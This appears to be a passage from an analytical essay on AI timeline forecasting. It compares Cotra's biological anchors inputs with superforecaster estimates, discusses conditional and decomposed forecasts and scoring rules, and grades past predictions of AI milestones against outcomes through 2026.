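Asking about intermediate inputs lets a critic check and correct parts of a forecast before its final date. Suppose a forecaster calculates an even chance of transformative AI by 2050 from the price of computation, the cost of the largest training run and the pace of algorithmic progress. A critic can look up this year's price of computation, forecast next year's, and correct that figure while leaving the others alone. If the forecaster gives only the odds and the date, a critic can do little except name another date, and both may wait decades for evidence.

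This is the main argument for asking about intermediate inputs. It holds only if the inputs that people can check are also the ones that affect the milestone's date, and if people forecast those inputs reasonably well. A 2022 forecasting tournament tested both conditions.

### Replacing Cotra's inputs with a tournament's

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biosecurity, climate change or existential risk in general. (Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.) The tournament had four stages and rewarded participants for forecasting accurately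 and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants debated in teams, and each team summarised its reasoning.

Three of the questions were close enough to inputs in Cotra's model for Hadshar to put the answers into the model. Just over 30 superforecasters answered each question.

| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, raised in 2022 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
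| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

These differences grow with time. By the superforecasters' figures, the largest training run in 2050 would cost

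$35 million × 2^(26/8.4) ≈ $300 million.

On the superforecasters' figures, a dollar would buy about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the training run would use about 2 × 10²⁸. On Cotra's original figures, a dollar would buy about 4 × 10²⁰ operations and spending would reach her ceiling of 1% of GDP, or roughly $500 billion, so the run would use about 2 × 10³² operations, ten thousand times as many. The superforecasters expect faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, which offsets perhaps a factor of fifty of that difference.

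The next table shows, for each year, the probability that somebody could afford the computation for transformative AI by then, with everything else in Cotra's model unchanged. The fast and slow cases use the ends of the superforecasters' ranges.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters', median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
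| Superforecasters', fast case | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters', slow case | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Hadshar treats the fast and slow cases as the ends of a 90% confidence interval. The range between them is probably wider than a 90% interval, because each case uses an extreme value for every input at once.

Most of the forty-year difference comes from two inputs, growth in spending and the fall in computing prices, and spending matters more. On spending, Cotra asked what companies would eventually pay for a transformative system and worked backwards from there. Many of the superforecasters started from the cost of recent training runs and applied a modest multiplier. One of their teams wrote that this cost had stayed at around $10 million for several years, and others expected a shortage of text to keep models small. On prices, Cotra gave more weight than the superforecasters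 did to new technologies such as optical computing.

Readers can check spending forecasts sooner than they can find out whether 2050 or 2090 was the closer date. By 2023 the largest training run had cost more than the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those figures cover all the company's work, not just one training run, but they are hard to reconcile with a cost that doubles every eight years.

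An input can be easy to check but hard to forecast. The superforecasters had excellent records on other subjects, yet their spending figures contributed more than any other input to delaying the calculated date by decades. Asking about inputs revealed the error in those figures within a year, though it did not make the superforecasters' views on AI more accurate.

Part of the disagreement arose because the questions did not match Cotra's inputs exactly. The institute asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra's revised figure allowed for the discounts of 50% or more that large companies get. The question about algorithms covered only image classification. Cotra had started from similar data but assumed slower progress, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. Wording affects surveys about inputs as well as surveys about dates.

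The tournament also left out the most influential input, the amount of computation that training would require. Hadshar notes that if the requirement were low enough, even the superforecasters' figures would be consistent with very short timelines. Their answers on spending and algorithms gave a median date of about 2090 in Cotra's model but 2065 in Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which estimates the requirement differently and uses newer data for some other inputs.

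It would have been hard to write a good question about the computing requirement, because nobody is ever likely to learn how much computation the methods of 2020 would have needed to produce transformative AI. Developers will have moved on to other methods long before they could find out. A question about chip prices, by contrast, resolves when a manufacturer publishes a price.

### The inputs that made Cotra's date too late

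*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, blogger Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective, compares Cotra's forecast growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but she did not account for longer training runs. She also far underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year when they became about 3 times as efficient. Physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute, which also accounts for algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7-fold.

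A simplified version of her model shows how much each error mattered. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10²³ operations, and her median requirement was roughly 10³⁵, which is twelve factors of ten away. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait is

12 / log₁₀ g

years. Cotra had spending double every two years and prices halve every two and a half, so physical computation would grow by a factor of 1.41 × 1.32 ≈ 1.9 a year. Multiplying by 1.3 for algorithms gives about 2.4. (The retrospective gives her expected growth as 3.6-fold, but that is also its figure for the measured growth of physical computation alone.)

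| Rates used | Physical computation | Algorithms | Combined | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2051 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 2036 |
| Only physical computation corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 2038 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 2032 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress moves the date by 15 years, which supports the retrospective's view that this error caused most of the forecast's inaccuracy. The table probably overstates the error in physical computation, because the simplified version leaves out Cotra's expectation that spending would jump to $1 billion by 2025. It also leaves out her ceilings on spending and algorithmic gains, which would have delayed the later dates.

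The error in the estimate of algorithmic progress had two parts. Cotra relied mainly on an image-recognition study in which the computation needed halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement per year. At that rate, the simplified version gives a date of 2044. Cotra had no data for lengthening the halving time to between two and three and a half years, but she did so, and this moved the date to 2051. The rest of the error came from the study itself, which measured progress on an easy task, matching an old image classifier. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

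Cotra acknowledged "massive room for judgment" in her adjustment. Because she published the number separately, critics could find the mistake and later modellers could fix it without starting again. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's 2023 model and a later one from Epoch AI kept Cotra's method of estimating the training requirement.

The retrospective reports that John Crox, who checked Davidson's model in 2025, got a date of about 2030 for full automation of the economy after putting in Epoch AI's measurements. But the measured growth rates only moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That share is much harder to measure than a growth rate, so the 2030 date is less of a straightforward correction than the retrospective suggests.

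A published input can also go unexamined for years. Cotra's central estimate was that the machine learning of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than a brain. She based this on comparisons of artificial devices with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In 2026 a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, pointed out that most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning. They would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or twenty years later, although algorithms improved enormously over that time. Alexander repeated the point in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed it, even though Cotra's report had been public for over five years and had attracted some very determined critics.

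### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Some disagreements are about how one event would affect another, so asking for each quantity on its own will not reveal them. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute piloted conditional questions, in which participants estimate the probability of one event assuming another has happened. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters.

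The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Participants first estimated the overall probability of this, then estimated it again assuming that AI systems had reached various levels of research ability by 2027.

| | Experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
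|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration, no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Under this condition, the gap between the groups shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concludes that finding out whether AI systems can compete with people on such projects would settle most of this disagreement. Neither group thought that beating people at RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would be strong evidence about acceleration, since many participants expected that to happen by 2027 anyway. Comparing the two results can help someone decide which tests to build.

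METR's conclusion holds only if the AI systems succeed. Let q be a person's credence that AI will master month-long projects, and x their credence in acceleration if it doesn't. A consistent superforecaster with the median answers would have

8% = 18% × q + x × (1 − q).

If q is 30%, x is about 3.7%, compared with about 19.8% for an expert with the median answers. So if AI systems failed at the projects, the gap would widen from 12 percentage points to 16.

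The experts' two answers are also puzzling, because adding the condition hardly changes their forecast. If a superforecaster and an expert both put x at 2%, the superforecaster's q is about 38% and the expert's is about 97%, which would make the expert nearly certain that AI will master month-long research by 2027. An expert who is less certain than that must believe that this ability has little effect on acceleration, which would be odd. The two answers may also be inconsistent, since each is the median of only eight responses and the medians may come from different people. Asking each person for q as well would distinguish these possibilities.

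The pilot also asked about extreme events, such as world energy consumption halving or doubling within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The gap must therefore come from differing beliefs about what fast AI progress would do to the world, rather than about how likely such progress is.

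The participants' explanations suggest that some of the gap between experts and superforecasters may come from participants interpreting the same condition differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI, and many thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent such large effects. METR treats the results as only suggestive because the sample was small and some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

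### Whether splitting a question improves the answer

Psychologists have tested decomposition, which means breaking a question into parts and combining the answers, on quantities whose true values they knew. In the 1994 study *Judgmental decomposition*, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong had 280 people make estimates for ten problems, some directly and some by multiplying estimates of the parts. Decomposition helped when the quantity was very large and people were very unsure of it, but it often made answers worse for more familiar quantities. In a 1993 study, Max Henrion and colleagues had people state whole probability distributions and found that decomposition improved neither accuracy nor calibration.

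The computation needed for transformative AI is large and uncertain, so the 1994 result gives some support to models like Cotra's. But the people in these experiments were estimating facts that already existed, and they were given a suitable way to break each problem into parts. AI forecasters have to choose the parts themselves and may leave out one that matters, as Cotra did with the length of training runs.

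How errors combine depends on whether they point the same way. Suppose that a model multiplies five inputs and that each is typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of

2^√5 ≈ 4.7.

If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of 2 in the same direction, their product is wrong by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. Cotra's estimates of growth rates mostly erred towards slower progress. This is a common risk when one person chooses all the inputs, since someone who makes cautious estimates of spending growth will probably make cautious estimates of algorithmic progress too.

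An error in a growth rate also compounds each year. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, when the true figure was 3.0. That makes her estimate of efficiency wrong by a factor of 2.3 after one year, about 65 after five and about 4,300 after ten. Early checks are therefore valuable, because one year of good data can reveal an error that would otherwise ruin the forecast for the following decade.

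Multiplying the probabilities of intermediate steps can make an event seem too unlikely. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a forum discussion that Yudkowsky started in 2025, he accuses Carlsmith of a "Multiple Stage Fallacy" in a report that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5%. The fallacy is to divide an event into many steps, give each a moderate probability, and multiply. Six steps at 60% each come to 0.6⁶, or about 5%. But each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened, and once five have happened, the sixth may be very likely. At 80% per step, the product is about 26%. The event might also happen without one of the steps. Still, listing the steps lets someone who distrusts a low product look for the step whose probability seems too low, which a single estimate of 5% doesn't allow.

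### Adjusting the inputs until the date looks right

Critics of explicit models often object that people can change the inputs until the model gives the date they already believed. Cotra's spreadsheet, for example, gave Cotra a median of about 2050. Kokotajlo recalls in a discussion that he changed each input to what he thought was right and got a median of about 2030. Another participant asked why he did not just admit that the intuition came first, if the method could produce either date equally well.

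Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think it had. He remembers that working with the model changed his intuitions, although he finds it hard to say exactly what caused what. He accepts that people generally fit models to their intuitions. He regards a model as a tool for expressing, refining and sometimes changing intuitions, and says that "the intuitions still play a central role."

This answer is candid, but an outsider can't tell from it whether the model changed Kokotajlo's mind or only confirmed what he already thought. The same question arises for Cotra. Few relevant studies of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so she could not have picked one to suit a preferred date. But she chose to slow the measured rate, which shifted the forecast by about seven years in the simplified model, and nobody can say what date she had in mind when she did so.

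A better defence, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory, is that the spreadsheet shows where Cotra's and Kokotajlo's intuitions differ, even if both chose inputs to fit them. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) traced the disagreement to a single question. If developers had the ideas of 2020 but a trillion times as much computation, enough to train a model with 10³⁵ operations, would they produce transformative AI within about five years? Cotra's distribution implied a probability of about 50%, while Kokotajlo put it at 90%. He calculated that raising Cotra's figure only to 80% would bring her median forward by about ten years, and called his other disagreements with her minor.

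He then described five projects that such computing power would allow. One was a game-playing model the size of a human brain, trained on thousands of games and the whole internet. Another was a simulated world in which artificial animals evolved under pressure to become intelligent. He invited people who forecast later dates to explain why none of the five would be transformative. This is a much better argument than one over whether the date is 2030 or 2050, because people can discuss what each project would lack.

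Asking about inputs separately can also show that similar forecasts rest on different assumptions. Kokotajlo reached about 2030 mainly by lowering the training requirement. Correcting the growth rates in the simplified model, while keeping Cotra's training requirement, gives 2032. Someone who accepted both changes would have to forecast an earlier date than either of these.

The effect of a disagreement about one input also depends on the values of the others. In the simplified model, a tenfold change in the training requirement moves the date by 2.6 years at Cotra's rate of growth, but by less than a year at the measured rate. This helps explain why Kokotajlo thought the requirement was so important in 2021, while the 2026 retrospective finds that the choice of anchors hardly mattered.

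A participant in the same discussion defends Cotra's approach as flawed but better than any other way of forecasting AI that people have tried. That may be fair, but the method leaves so much freedom that it needs safeguards against modellers choosing inputs to get a particular date. Modellers can choose the inputs before they see the resulting date. It is better still if the inputs come from people who aren't thinking about the date at all, as they largely did in the tournament. The superforecasters who said $35 million were answering a question about training costs, and they could hardly have been aiming for the date of 2090 that Hadshar later calculated.

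### Collecting inputs in a survey

The tournament and the pilot suggest how a survey like ESPAI could ask for inputs without becoming much longer. AI Impacts already gives each respondent only some of its questions, so it could ask one random group about the cost of the largest training run, another about computing prices and another about algorithms. Each group would forecast one, three and ten years ahead, so the earliest answers could be scored before the next round. Dividing the questions this way would also prevent any one respondent from steering the calculated date.

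Respondents should see the latest measurements before they answer. In the tournament, some forecasters relied on outdated prices and predicted future costs higher than what people were already paying. The questions should also use the same definitions as the model, for example the price a large company pays rather than the retail price.

Nobody can score forecasts of the training requirement, so it needs a different kind of question. With little change to Kokotajlo's thought experiment, a survey could ask how likely transformative AI would be within five years, given today's methods and a stated amount of computation. Asking about several amounts would give a distribution that a modeller could use directly. Machine learning researchers can probably answer this question better than they can name a year, because it concerns what their methods can do.

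For events that may change the pace of progress, respondents would give three probabilities: that the event happens, that progress accelerates if it does, and that progress accelerates if it doesn't. In the METR pilot, this would have shown whether the experts really were almost certain that AI would master month-long projects. After the 2022 tournament, Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute listed early warning indicators among the topics they wanted to study next. These answers would help identify useful indicators, which are events that would change people's forecasts substantially and that people are not already sure will happen.

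Some respondents should answer every question, including a direct one about the date. A survey that divides all the inputs between groups cannot detect that one input depends on another. For example, several of the tournament's forecasters expected cheaper computation to hold spending down. These respondents could also see the date their inputs imply. Cotra's model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when run with the superforecasters' inputs, but the median superforecaster, asked directly, had said 3.75%. Nobody showed the superforecasters both figures and asked which one they wanted to change.

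## Forecasts that can now be checked

HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can yet tell whether 2042 or 2098 is the more accurate forecast. But survey respondents, panel members and scenario writers also predicted dates for many smaller events, and by late 2026 a good number of these had either happened or failed to happen on time.

### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

In 2023 AI Impacts asked when AI could solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics "without more input from humans." Examples included the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance after 27 years, in 2050, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks, according to Grace and colleagues. In the December 2024 round, that date was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

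According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, but nobody has formally validated the result yet, and validation could take several years. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another Millennium Prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The newsletter Understanding AI covered the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

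A strict judge could refuse to count the Riemann proof, because the survey's wording rules out further human input. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Another candidate is a conjecture that had been open for 80 years. OpenAI announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved it, as the Washington Post describes. The survey asks only when a task becomes feasible, meaning that a leading lab could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so the right date may be earlier than these announcements. On any reasonable reading, the forecast was more than 25 years too late.

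It also fits badly with the rest of the survey. In the December 2024 round, respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better than people (HLMI) by 2042, twelve years before their date for a machine solving one old mathematics problem. A respondent could defend this by saying that human mathematicians rarely solve such problems, so a machine could outperform them and still need years. I doubt many respondents had this in mind, since AI Impacts gives each person only some of the questions and few would have compared the two dates.

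### How to score a date

When an event arrives before a forecaster's median date, the forecast should be judged by how much probability it gave to an arrival that early. The early arrival alone does not show that the forecast was wrong, because half of all events should arrive before their median dates if the forecaster's medians are good.

Suppose that at the end of 2024 someone gave the mathematics task a 50% chance by the end of 2054, and thought a solution equally likely in each year if none had come before. Their chance of a solution by the end of 2026 would be

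1 − 0.5^(2/30) ≈ 4.5%.

One way to score this forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The stated probability was 4.5% and the event happened, so the penalty is (1 − 0.045)² ≈ 0.91, close to the worst possible score of 1. The Brier score is the average penalty over many questions. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

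The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. Squared error makes the expected outcome the best answer, as it does for LEAP's predicted votes, and for a yes-or-no event the expected outcome is the event's probability. The distance between the median and the actual date would be a poorer measure because it ignores the rest of the curve.

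A single bad score proves little, because events with a probability of 4.5% do happen. Among 39 tasks, we should expect one or two such early arrivals even if every forecast is sound. The table therefore covers ten tasks, each with a median date well after 2026, and gives the Brier score for forecasters who state the same chance of arrival by 2026 for all ten.

| Stated chance for each task | Score if two arrive | Score if six arrive |
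|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten tasks a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date. If two arrive, both do so years before their median forecast dates, but this forecaster still has the best score in the table. Six arrivals would suggest bias, because if the tasks are independent and 20% is correct, six or more would arrive only about 0.6% of the time.

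But AI tasks are not independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance of some general advance, such as a much better training method, which would give each task an 80% chance of arriving by 2026. Without it, each has a 5% chance. The overall chance for each task is still

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%,

but the probability of six or more arrivals is now about 19%. A forecaster could have had exactly the right probabilities and seen six tasks arrive early because one gamble went the other way.

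Since 2024, AI systems have become much better at mathematics, programming and computer use at about the same time, and largely for the same reasons. The many benchmark results that exceeded forecasts were therefore not all independent surprises. This doesn't excuse every miss, though. If a common cause makes milestones arrive earlier than forecasters expect year after year, they should have given it more weight.

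### Early and late tasks in the surveys of researchers

The 2016 survey has had the longest time to be tested. Levermore (2023) judged which of its 32 narrow tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023. The experts' answers implied that AI would have achieved about nine by then, and Levermore counted ten. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21.

Levermore also lengthened and shortened all the experts' predicted waits to test whether a less or more optimistic group would have done better. Multiplying the waits by 1.5 would have given a score of 0.26 or 0.27 (the post gives both), and dividing them by 1.5 would have given 0.29, so the experts were about right on the general pace.

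The score of 0.21 is only slightly better than a simple alternative would have achieved. Someone who expected nine of the 32 tasks to arrive, but had no idea which, could have given every task a 28% chance (9/32) and scored about 0.22. The gap is small partly because Levermore rounded the experts' probabilities down. If a task's 10% date had passed and its 50% date had not, he scored it as a 10% forecast. Six such tasks happened. Each added 0.81 to the total penalty, and together they make up over 70% of it. But the experts had given those tasks a probability between 10% and 50%. Six of the 20 tasks in that range is 30%, which is about what the experts should have expected.

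In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecast dates with what had happened. Six tasks had come earlier than the 2016 medians and six were late. Against the 2022 round, which asked about the same tasks, nine were early and none were late.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
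| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |

The outcomes are Alexander's judgements, except for the last, which concerns the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. A post in the mailing-list thread *AI Mathematicians* reports that an AI system scored 118 out of 120 on a Putnam exam where the best of 3,988 human entrants got 90. This result came about 25 years earlier than the 2016 median forecast and slightly earlier than the 2022 one, so the later group was far more accurate on this task.

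The count of nine early and none late is weaker evidence than it looks, because the earliest median in the 2022 round was 2024 and no task could have been late when Alexander was writing in 2023. The stronger evidence against the forecasts is that the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Some, including the poker win, had happened before the survey.

Respondents may have assumed that a question about a finished task must mean something harder. Alexander checks this with five tasks that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. He suspects that people give a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, whatever the date. If they always answer "about six years", the forecast will be excellent six years before the task is achieved and terrible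 three months before. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical median moved three years later, halfway between no change, as expected if respondents had kept to the same dates, and six years, as expected if they had kept to the same waits.

The mathematics question is an extreme case of the same pattern. Forecasts put the solution 27 years away in 2023 and about 30 years away in 2024, but it came less than two years after the 2024 forecast.

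Judges do not always agree on outcomes. Levermore counted the history essay as not yet achieved in February 2023, while Alexander counted it as achieved that year. For some tasks, the wording still leaves the outcome unclear. The 2023 survey gave an even chance that by 2045 AI could routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove." Todd notes that AI systems had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, but people had posed them.

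### Panels and tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts and superforecasters about AI since 2022, and both groups have mostly underestimated its progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

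How much better the experts did depends on the scoring rule. On the olympiad question, the forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% get Brier penalties of 0.95 and 0.84, which are similarly bad. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, uses −ln p as the penalty for an event that happens. It gives 3.8 and 2.5, a much larger difference, because the gap between logarithmic penalties depends on the ratio of the probabilities, and 8.6% is nearly four times 2.3%.

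The superforecasters' trouble was with AI, rather than with new technology or forecasting in general. Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about green hydrogen, with a median forecast of $4.50 a kilogram when the actual price in 2024 was $7.50. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects from pandemics to nuclear war, and finds the two groups about equally accurate.

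LEAP, the institute's continuing panel, has a similar record on benchmarks. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most members' forecasts. AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average. AI systems had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

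One cause of Todd's own error was treating benchmark points as equal steps. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the odds of solving a problem, and a similar improvement would take a system from 10% to about 20%, not 12%. People who expect a fixed number of points a year will greatly underestimate progress while scores are low.

Some panelists anticipated the result on the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro, though the median forecast does not show this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

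In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May METR measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which was above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

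For the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by 31 December, it would have to double about every seven months. METR's published doubling times were shorter. Extended from 1.5 hours on 20 April, they give these figures for the end of the year:

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10.9 hours |

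All three groups' medians were below the slowest trend. Todd forecast six hours and thought in October that this was on track. Extrapolating the trend seems to have done better than the panel here, though the choice of period changes the result by a factor of three.

### One event scored three ways

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* also reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This wording clearly covers a proof that a person guided. The forecast event has happened, so the Brier penalty is 0.4² = 0.16, a good score. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, for a penalty of 0.93² ≈ 0.86.

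The median expert and Todd answered questions with different deadlines, so their scores don't show that the median expert foresaw the breakthrough better. The same person could have forecast 7% by 2027 and 60% by 2040 without contradiction, and would have received both scores.

On a Metaculus (2024) question about the same kind of achievement, only 17 forecasters took part, and their median was December 2035. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish the proof. Waiting for publication makes the date later, and the Riemann proof might never count. The same year's events in mathematics could therefore count as a success for LEAP, a failure for Todd and an open question on Metaculus.

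### A survey about a single year

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked for forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI later compared the median answers with the results.

| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
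| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

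These benchmark forecasts are much better than those of the other groups. But the respondents were not typical. The AI Digest recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. They also had to forecast only a year ahead.

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 24%. This was already higher than the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. The overall median of 40% came very close to the actual result largely because some people answered after the announcement.

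Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no better at forecasting the benchmarks than those who expected it later. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. People who forecast next year's test scores well can evidently still disagree about what those scores mean for HLMI.

The worst miss was on revenue. Many respondents doubled or tripled the current figure. The figure in the question was out of date, but even tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold. The respondents were unusually confident about AI, yet they underestimated its revenue growth and expected the public to worry about it more than it did.

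They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for its models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, so their average Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system.

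### The pace of AI 2027

A scenario is harder to score because it describes one sequence of events without probabilities, but its writers can compare its pace with that of actual events. In February 2026, the AI 2027 team estimated that progress had reached about two thirds of the scenario's pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By October, Todd was citing the team's later estimate of 70% to 90% and considered the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts available.

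These percentages imply moderate delays. Take an event that the scenario places in July 2027, 27 months after publication. At two thirds of the scenario's pace, it would happen after about 40 months, in August 2028. At 90%, it would happen after 30 months, in October 2027.

AI revenue has grown faster than AI 2027 predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Observer also finds the scenario's account of AI agents broadly right, with large advances in coding and research and a disappointing start for consumer products such as shopping assistants. How closely the overall pace of progress matches the scenario depends on how much weight the scorer gives to each of these results.

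Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median falls later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027. If 2027 passes without AGI, the scenario's date will be wrong, but that will be only very weak evidence against the forecast behind it.

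### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasters expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, tracks prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it listed five as settled, four of them as misses. Three of the misses came from heads of AI companies: Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code. The fourth was computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's old forecast that radiologists would soon be obsolete. The one success was the prediction of an AI gold medal at the mathematics olympiad in 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

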